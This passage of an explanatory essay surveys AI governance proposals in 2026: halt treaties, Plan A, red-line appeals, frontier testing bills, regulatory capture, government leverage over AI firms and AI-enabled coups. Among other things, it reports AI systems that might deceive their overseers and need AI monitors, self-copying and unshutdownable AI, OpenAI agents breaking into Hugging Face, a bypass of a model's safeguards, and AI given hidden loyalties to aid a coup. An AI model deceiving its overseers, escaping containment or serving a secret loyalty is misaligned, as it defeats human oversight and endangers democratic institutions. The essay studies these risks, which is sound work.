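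Publishing research is supposed to expose unsafe practices and let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the best AI. The trained models would stay private, because anyone who obtained one could remove its safeguards, and a secret project could use it to reach superintelligence quickly.

Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so a race that restarted after a collapse would be faster than the one the treaty had stopped. As a remedy, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* proposes putting the new data centres where a rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, China would destroy its chips before American and Canadian forces could take them, and the United States would do the same in Mongolia. This is hard to imagine, since each government would have to put some of its most valuable machines within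 its rival's reach. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if the arrangement to destroy them is reliable.

#### Why not stop completely?

Plan A and the 2025 draft disagree about whether more capable AI would help make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. A billion expert-level AI systems thinking a hundred times faster than people might solve it in a few years, if they were honest. Because they might not be, Plan A would keep them in guarded data centres and have other AI systems monitor them.

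Scher and colleagues call a similar idea an irresponsible gamble. AI systems weak enough to control may not be able to solve the problem, and stronger ones may deceive the people who rely on them. A complete halt avoids that gamble but has to last longer. Plan A says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, but accepts that someone who expects a treaty to last should prefer a complete halt.

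Neither group promises success. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15 percent.

### Calls for red lines

Two public appeals are less demanding and have many more supporters. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Rome Declaration came out of a three-day meeting that the Vatican hosted in July 2026. Its full text is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

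| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who wrote or signed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations, large unmonitored chip clusters, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Plan A | Secret AI research, and AI above a ceiling that the United States and China raise together | The AI Futures Project |
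| Global call for red lines | Governments would choose. Examples include AI control of nuclear launches, AI that copies itself without permission, and AI that people cannot shut down | More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, and more than 90 organisations |
| Rome Declaration | Automated decisions to launch nuclear weapons, "reckless" use of AI in nuclear command, and fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor or halt | Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders |

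The global call has signatories on both sides of the race, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Xue Lan and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They could all sign partly because the campaign endorses no specific red line. One red line it gives as an example, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, comes from the UNESCO recommendation that China joined without giving up its own surveillance.

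The Rome signatories include Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Adibuah's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* counts more than 200 signatories, while CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) gives that figure for participants in the meeting. The declaration also calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI but does not specify how much or for how long. A government that signed the declaration could continue automating AI research as long as it believed it could switch the system off.

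Red lines are easier to accept than a halt because most AI companies could respect them without changing their plans. Their weakness is that a developer may not discover that a model crosses one, for example by being able to copy itself, until after training it, whereas a limit on training applies beforehand. By early December 2026, less than a month before the global call's deadline, governments had not agreed on any binding global limit on what AI may be able to do.

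### Present leaders and lost benefits

Critics object that a treaty would permanently entrench the countries that lead in AI today. Under the 2025 draft, other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them. India or France would have to obey rules that the United States and China could change without its consent. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members. They also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties even though it treats nuclear powers differently from everyone else. But that treaty at least committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

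Plan A has a similar problem, since Alexander describes the other countries as observers without a real vote. They would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Plan A is better at preventing a few companies from staying ahead, because their rivals could read their research. Plan A therefore predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose it strongly.

The United States would also have to give up its lead, which supporters of primacy regard as its best protection. Alexander argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. A US government would accept such a treaty only if it feared losing control of AI more than it valued winning.

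A treaty would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. According to Semafor, people who want faster AI progress have criticised Plan A, arguing that superintelligence will not inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the benefits only if they avoid the risks. In the Plan A scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, while the rest live on a public dividend. The 2025 draft would give up much more, although existing models and specialised medical research would remain available.

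The length of delay that can be justified depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that waiting would remove a 10 percent chance that it kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss from not waiting is 800 million lives, about as many as are lost in 13 years at the current rate, so a delay of up to 13 years would be justified. A 1 percent risk would justify only about 16 months. Justifying a halt of several decades therefore requires a higher estimate of the risk, a more modest view of the benefits or some concern for future generations.

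### Surveillance and the power to enforce

The draft's research ban would intrude on people's lives more than its chip rules would. Governments would monitor where some scientists worked, and a professor could break the law by teaching a better way to train AI. The ban has a precedent in the United States, where information about nuclear weapons has been secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen discovers it. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

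Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative could be worse, because if training methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI, and governments might try to monitor them. Plan A would open AI research to inspection but keep customers' conversations private. Such limits on inspection are more reassuring in a country with independent courts. China would have to protect whistleblowers who reported its secret projects to foreigners, and it is hard to believe it would.

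A treaty could also give dangerous power to whoever enforces it. The drafters argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers and a public explanation of each attack.

Under their draft, the Executive Council is supposed to review whether each protective action was necessary, but it decides by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country outside the treaty, it could block any finding against itself. The United States and China could also each veto a special inspection of a suspicious site on their own territory. The two strongest members could therefore escape rules that would bind smaller countries. An independent panel to review attacks would help, but neither government is likely to accept one.

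Plan A avoids a central enforcer at first, but the scenario eventually gives AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons. According to Alexander, governments would do this once people were certain that the systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, so that no leader could launch a senseless attack. People would still make ordinary policy. The signatories of the Rome Declaration also want to slow AI down, but they want nuclear weapons to stay under "meaningful human control".

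## The case for dividing responsibility among citizens, firms and government

Calls for human control of AI do not specify which humans should have it. Supporters of shared responsibility think citizens, firms and governments should divide that control, because each group lacks something needed to govern AI. They would give each group its own powers and enough information to check the others.

### Why no one should govern AI alone

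Engineers at AI firms see what a new model can do before anyone outside does, and they understand best how it might fail. But investors and customers reward the firms for releasing models quickly, and voters don't elect them.

A government can legally fine a company, search its offices and order it to stop, but its officials usually know less about AI than the people they regulate. A government with sole control of advanced AI could also use it against its own population. Firms and government must both answer to citizens, because a democratic government acts in their name. But most citizens can't judge a technical report, and they vote only every few years.

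In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Amodei cites as one precedent the East India Company, a private business that came to rule much of India. Amodei wants mandatory testing to restrain firms and new civil liberties to restrain the state. For example, government agencies could no longer buy personal data in bulk from brokers, and anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

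That last idea fits the argument in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A weak state can't protect people from violence, and a strong state becomes a tyranny if society is weak. Free countries stay in the "corridor" between these outcomes only if state and society keep growing stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In ancient Athens, for example, the state became more capable as citizens gained the power to exile a politician for ten years by a vote. By this reasoning, an agency that can halt AI projects needs new public checks from the day it opens.

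The theory is less helpful about firms, because it does not treat companies that can bargain with the state as a separate party. Chung and Schiff (2025) found a similar gap in *AI and the Social Contract*, when they judged AI governance by the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. These philosophers asked what makes a government's power legitimate, but private companies now share control of AI with governments. Chung and Schiff combine the five theories into one standard, which includes accountability, protection of rights and public participation. These aims can conflict, since a public consultation takes months and a dangerous model may need a decision the same day.

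### Promises abroad depend on rules at home

A government that can't control its firms can't make reliable promises about them to other countries. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which negotiators have to reach a deal with foreigners that people at home will also accept. He uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks its word because it can't deliver at home.

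The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could fail in this way, because it relies on the company that lost control of an AI agent to tell its own government. The leading bill on frontier AI, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay would allow 15 days. Fifteen days would be far too late to stop Chinese commanders from mistaking the agent for an American attack, and 72 hours may also be too late.

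Congress has moved slowly on such rules. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. California already requires developers to report incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which does not conduct foreign policy.

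Public consent affects how long a country keeps an international commitment. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate to approve it. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. A Chinese negotiator who expects the same to happen to an AI agreement has less reason to make concessions for it.

Amodei would start with domestic rules and extend them internationally. A coalition of democracies would adopt compatible testing laws, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, then admit any country that met its standards. The testing rules could spread this way, but the chip policy would confirm China's complaint about exclusive "small circles".

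### The Social Contract for the AI Age

Boston Global Forum and Club de Madrid made an early attempt to write down who owes what to whom. Boston Global Forum is a think tank co-founded by Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, and Club de Madrid is an association of former presidents and prime ministers. They called for a new social contract in 2019 and developed it through a series of meetings, according to Boston Global Forum's *The Birth of the Social Contract for the AI Age (2019–2020)* (2025). The final text, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), has ten signatories, including Dukakis and Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet, as well as a former president of Latvia.

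The contract aims to balance power among five groups, which it calls "power centers".

| Centre of power | Main rights and duties |
|---|---|
| Citizens | May control their own data, withhold it from businesses and use the internet freely. Must pay taxes, supply census data and not hack or spread disinformation |
| Governments | Take the leading role. Must pass laws so that AI benefits society, provide a safety net and make their own use of AI easy to audit |
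| Firms | Must allow independent audits and follow common standards, with penalties if they don't |
| Civil society | Monitors governments and firms, helps to write the rules and helps people to pool their data |
| AI assistants | Help users to follow the standards, and take part in "mutual support and supervision" with the other centres |

The same rules would apply between countries. The text compares the contract to TCP/IP, the shared rules that let different computers exchange data. The text also calls for a code of ethics, a UN convention on AI and a specialised UN agency. Companies would have incentives to do business only with companies and countries that uphold the contract. A Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance would enforce the contract worldwide.

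An earlier version, *Framework For Social Contract 2020* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020), named eight countries as the alliance's first members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan. The final text dropped the list but kept the alliance. China would be very unlikely to accept a global rule enforced by an alliance of democracies.

#### What the contract leaves vague

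The contract does not explain how the five centres would check one another. It gives none of them a vote or a veto, and names no one to settle a dispute between, say, a government and a firm. It requires audits but does not define a failed one. The list of centres also seems to have been unsettled. In an article for the United Nations, Choucri (2020), an MIT political scientist and co-author of the contract, first listed AI innovators and ethics analysts as centres of power, then replaced both with AI assistants when setting out each centre's duties.

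Under the contract, communities of users should govern AI assistants, the strangest of the five. But the companies that train the assistants can change how they behave, and an assistant that a company controls is a poor check on that company.

More worryingly, the contract proposes a system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals by how much they help uphold norms and laws. It would also let citizens exchange work that benefits society for money or services. Together, these proposals come close to the social scoring that UNESCO's members rejected a year later. The contract doesn't specify who would run the system, though its operator would have great power over everyone else.

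Some people at the launch conference saw that the main gap was enforcement. Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020) records that Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, thought the core question was how to enforce laws on AI. He called global enforcement a noble hope but said there were very few examples of it in history.

#### What followed

*Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Choucri, 2022) turned some of the ideas into an outline for an international accord. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence International Accord* lists a system for responding to violations among the remaining tasks, so the accord, like the contract, lacks one. Boston Global Forum's *2020 — Social Contract for the AI Age* (2025) credits the contract with shaping early international discussions, but the results it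 names are mostly later initiatives linked to the organisation itself, such as the Boston Finance Accord, and include no law or treaty. The Council of Europe's convention had separate origins. A Council committee was already studying AI in 2020, and its vice-chair spoke at the launch conference.

### Co-regulation: who tests, and who can say no

In co-regulation, the state sets goals and enforces them while firms and other parties help write and check the detailed rules. Co-regulation can supply the procedures that the Social Contract lacks. Its most developed example for AI is mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

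Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. AI models above a certain size would have to pass outside tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's framework gives the details. The FRONTIER Act follows a similar plan and has sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

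| Question | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need outside testing? | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI |
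| Who tests? | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An evaluator with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Who can block a model? | A government agency, either directly or through a court | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |

#### Setting the threshold

Companies know best how much training a dangerous model needs, but each would gain from a threshold just above its own models. Both plans therefore have legislators set the first threshold and officials review it. Anthropic would have an agency review the threshold every year with advice from industry, academics and civil society. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually work better.

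The FRONTIER Act has a serious flaw here, because the under secretary of commerce in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computation needed to train a model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it.

#### Running the tests

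Under Anthropic's framework, developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An outside evaluator then sees the full results, gets access to the company's most capable models and publishes a judgement. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random when the stakes are high.

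The FRONTIER Act relies on licences instead. The Commerce Department would license only evaluators that are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored its advice. After each report, the company would have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether those fixes are enough.

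Neither plan is as strict as the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, but the FRONTIER Act requires an assessment only once every six months, so a company could release a model between assessments. FAA certification is also imperfect. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

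The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another plan, which would have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The strength of such a rule depends on how many testers the government hires.

#### Blocking a release, and appealing

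Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives real help to people who want to make a deadly virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who thinks the risk is imminent must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model if it poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and can cover development and internal use as well as release. The secretary must give written reasons and consult the under secretary, but doesn't need the under secretary's consent. One political appointee would therefore hold most of the power, and might treat the president's critics more harshly than the president's friends.

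Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency could act only on specified failures, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. It might need a court order, or a temporary one in emergencies. Developers could appeal through a fast-track review. The framework describes no appeal for people who think the agency has been too lenient.

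A draft bill from Anthropic that Politico published in October 2026 contained weaker options. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that evaluators would certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court. The harm would have to be as large as the FRONTIER Act requires, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The judge would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the company and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

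Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft bill was better than the FRONTIER Act at dealing with AI that escapes containment, a subject that became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to strengthen the House bill on the same point. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised to revise its draft.

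Hashim attributes the draft's weakness to Anthropic's fear of a "capricious executive branch". The fear is reasonable, but the company's own June framework addressed it better. A temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it would protect companies from political favouritism without leaving a dangerous model in use during a long trial.

#### Where citizens enter

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a demanding role for the public in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), partly to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Public interest groups would see everything the regulator sees, have a seat in its negotiations with firms and be able to sue as the regulator can. The testing plans give citizens much less:

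- **Information:** Both plans would have companies publish reports with sensitive parts removed. The FRONTIER Act exempts the evaluators' reports that the government holds from freedom-of-information requests.
- **A seat:** Anyone could comment on draft rules under the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic would consult civil society about who is covered. Neither gives the public a vote.
- **The right to sue:** State attorneys general, most of whom voters elect, could sue under the FRONTIER Act. Members of the public could report an incident in confidence, but the under secretary would have to read only the companies' reports.

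Citizens might also lose some of their current influence. Hashim notes that both the FRONTIER Act and the leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states had been trying different approaches, though they had passed only modest laws close to existing industry practice. If either proposal became law, voters who got no response from Congress could no longer turn to their state legislature for stronger rules.

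### Giving the public a vote: the labour precedent

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which the Treaty of Versailles created in 1919, gives people outside government and business a formal vote. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. They vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own government. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes.

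Under these rules, the groups have reason to compromise. Suppose 100 countries attend, which makes 400 votes. If every employer opposes a convention but all the governments and workers support it, it passes with 300. But if 17 governments side with the employers, the opponents have 134 votes and can block it. In an AI body with the same rules, companies could not block a testing standard on their own, but they would need the support of only a few governments to do so.

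Workers can also act against a government that breaks its promises. In 1996 worker delegates filed a complaint about forced labour in Myanmar, which had ratified the ILO's convention against it. A commission of inquiry confirmed in 1998 that forced labour was widespread, and in 2000 the ILO's conference asked members to review their relations with the country. Under Amodei's plan, citizens could advise on the rules but could not file such a complaint.

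It's harder to say who would cast the citizens' votes on AI. Trade unions have members, elected leaders and the power to strike. Campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots have expertise, but the public did not choose them. A citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot might be a fairer choice for the third seat.

The ILO has weaknesses that an AI body would probably share. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified 14 of more than 190. Conventions usually take two annual conferences to negotiate, which is a long time in AI. Employers have disputed since 2012 whether one of the main conventions protects a right to strike, and in 2023 the ILO had to ask the International Court of Justice to settle the question.

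The arrangement also assumes workers and employers are free to disagree with their government. China's worker delegates come from a union federation that the Communist Party controls. A Chinese citizens' delegate on AI would probably repeat the government's position, while an American one could vote against the US government. Sharing power in this way might make American promises more credible, but China would need other means, such as inspections, to do the same for its own.

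## The case against close partnership between government and AI firms

Citizens, firms and government can check one another only if each is willing to oppose the others. Critics of close partnership think governments and AI companies have strong reasons to avoid opposing each other. Companies want contracts, light regulation and protection from competitors, while governments want the best AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. If each gives the other what it wants, voters may be unable to restrain either.

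Cooperation could endanger democracy in three ways. Firms could come to control their regulator, officials could gain private leverage over firms, or a small group could use AI to replace the people whose refusal to obey has limited rulers in the past. Events in 2026 partly test each.

### How firms capture a regulator

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railways. Five years later Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish it. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would take the railways' side more often as it aged.

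Regulatory capture can happen without bribes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials and a few companies hold most of the resources. All of this is true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise ask people who have it, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer. Those companies then help define what is dangerous and how to test for it. Officials may come to judge a proposed rule by whether the leading companies like it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company with a temporary lead could shape regulation to make its power permanent.

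It can be hard to tell useful help from undue influence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to its models, help from its staff and significant computing power. An agency needs most of this help to test a model properly, but if it runs its tests on a company's computers, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass, so they may adopt the companies' scale.

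The industry spends heavily on elections too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, and the spending does not prove that Congress has changed its mind. But a legislator could drop an AI bill to avoid becoming the next target without voters finding out.

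Anthropic's leaked draft bill is more direct evidence. The company had been circulating it privately in Congress, and it was weaker than the company's own public framework. A company that supports weaker rules in private than in public is behaving much as the theory of capture predicts. But Congress had not adopted the draft, and the leak led Anthropic to promise changes, so the episode shows only that a company tried to write its own rules.

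Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, which could also put pressure on a central regulator. If these groups captured it, they would make the rules too strict. This risk is a good reason to be wary of giving one agency all the power, but it does little to justify having no rules.

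### How officials gain leverage over firms

The government can also influence the companies. If officials can stop a company's main product at any time without having to publish their reasons, the company can't tell what would satisfy them, so it agrees to requests that no law requires. Neither side has much reason to talk about the arrangement, so courts and voters may never learn of it.

Most of these conditions existed in the United States by the summer of 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before anyone else outside the company, and can work with officials to choose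 the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Under one clause, none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

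Researchers at Amazon raised the concern after bypassing Fable's safeguards and getting it to find software flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but it also claimed that the government's own AI testing centre thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

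The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

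*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. No statute requires a company to ask permission, but every company has seen what may happen if it displeases the government. The threat is especially serious for a company that wants to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to do so, and that the risk of the government turning off its models again could hinder the listing.

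#### The secret framework

The Trump administration finished its testing framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued a month later under the Freedom of Information Act. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously but objects that nobody outside the executive branch oversees the process.

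The government soon released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then refused to hand over the most important documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of withheld records, which includes the seven-page framework itself and 28 messages that told AI companies which partners could have early access. The government cited national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds.

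Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would help hackers. Keeping the names of participating companies from the public is harder to justify. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

There is no public evidence that officials have used this power to help their friends. The Center for American Progress offers only hypothetical abuses, such as officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But nobody outside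 could tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

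Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need, even in established democracies. A government might first automate parts of its army and civil service simply to save money or react faster. Each person it replaces is one fewer who could refuse an order, resign or warn a journalist. The system's loyalty then matters a great deal, and it could fail in several ways:

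- Leaders could openly build AI that obeys them personally and not the law.
- Developers could give AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that it behaves normally until they need it.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower danger that does not require a conspiracy. A government with automated police and soldiers has less reason to worry about angering its security forces or the communities they come from, and it might use AI to predict protests and break them up.

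Close partnership makes these dangers worse because it can combine the best AI models, which a president can't build, with an army, which a company doesn't have.

Nobody has staged such a coup, and Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant skills. AI may be close to that level in hacking, though it is much further from being able to replace an army. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

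As armies come to rely on AI, a company's refusal to supply it may matter as much as a soldier's refusal to fight. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. One company's refusal does little to restrain the government if a rival will take the work. An elected government can also fairly object to a private company deciding how the country's army may fight.

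#### The OpenAI dismissals

Refusal by company employees matters too, since they are the people most likely to notice a hidden loyalty or an improper deal. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

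The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

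Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can have a genuine confidentiality rule and enforce it most strictly against its critics. The case shows how quickly a company can remove people who might object, and their colleagues may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. However, the case did not involve AI replacing anyone, and there is no sign that the government was involved.

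### Remedies

Published rules would reduce private leverage the most. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish which models the rules cover, what would make a model fail, how long officials have to decide and who gets early access. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow independent audits.

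Courts could then check whether officials had followed the rules, but they are slow. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, less time than most lawsuits need to get started. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any system for licensing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should include free-speech protections, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A rule like the one for films would make it harder for officials to punish a company by delaying.

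To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The auditors would need to be independent of both the company and the government, because either might be responsible for a secret loyalty.

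Having several suppliers is not enough protection if they all depend on the same company. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing power works only if no single coalition can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a court, Congress and a loyal army unit could each order a halt to a hijacked military AI, but all needed the same cloud company to carry out the order. Conspirators who controlled that company could block all three orders. If the army unit used a different cloud company, the conspirators would need more accomplices. Competition law can help preserve such alternatives by blocking mergers and exclusive deals, although it may also stop companies from agreeing to slow down.

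Whistleblower protection would make dissent less risky. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect a researcher who took a concern to one.

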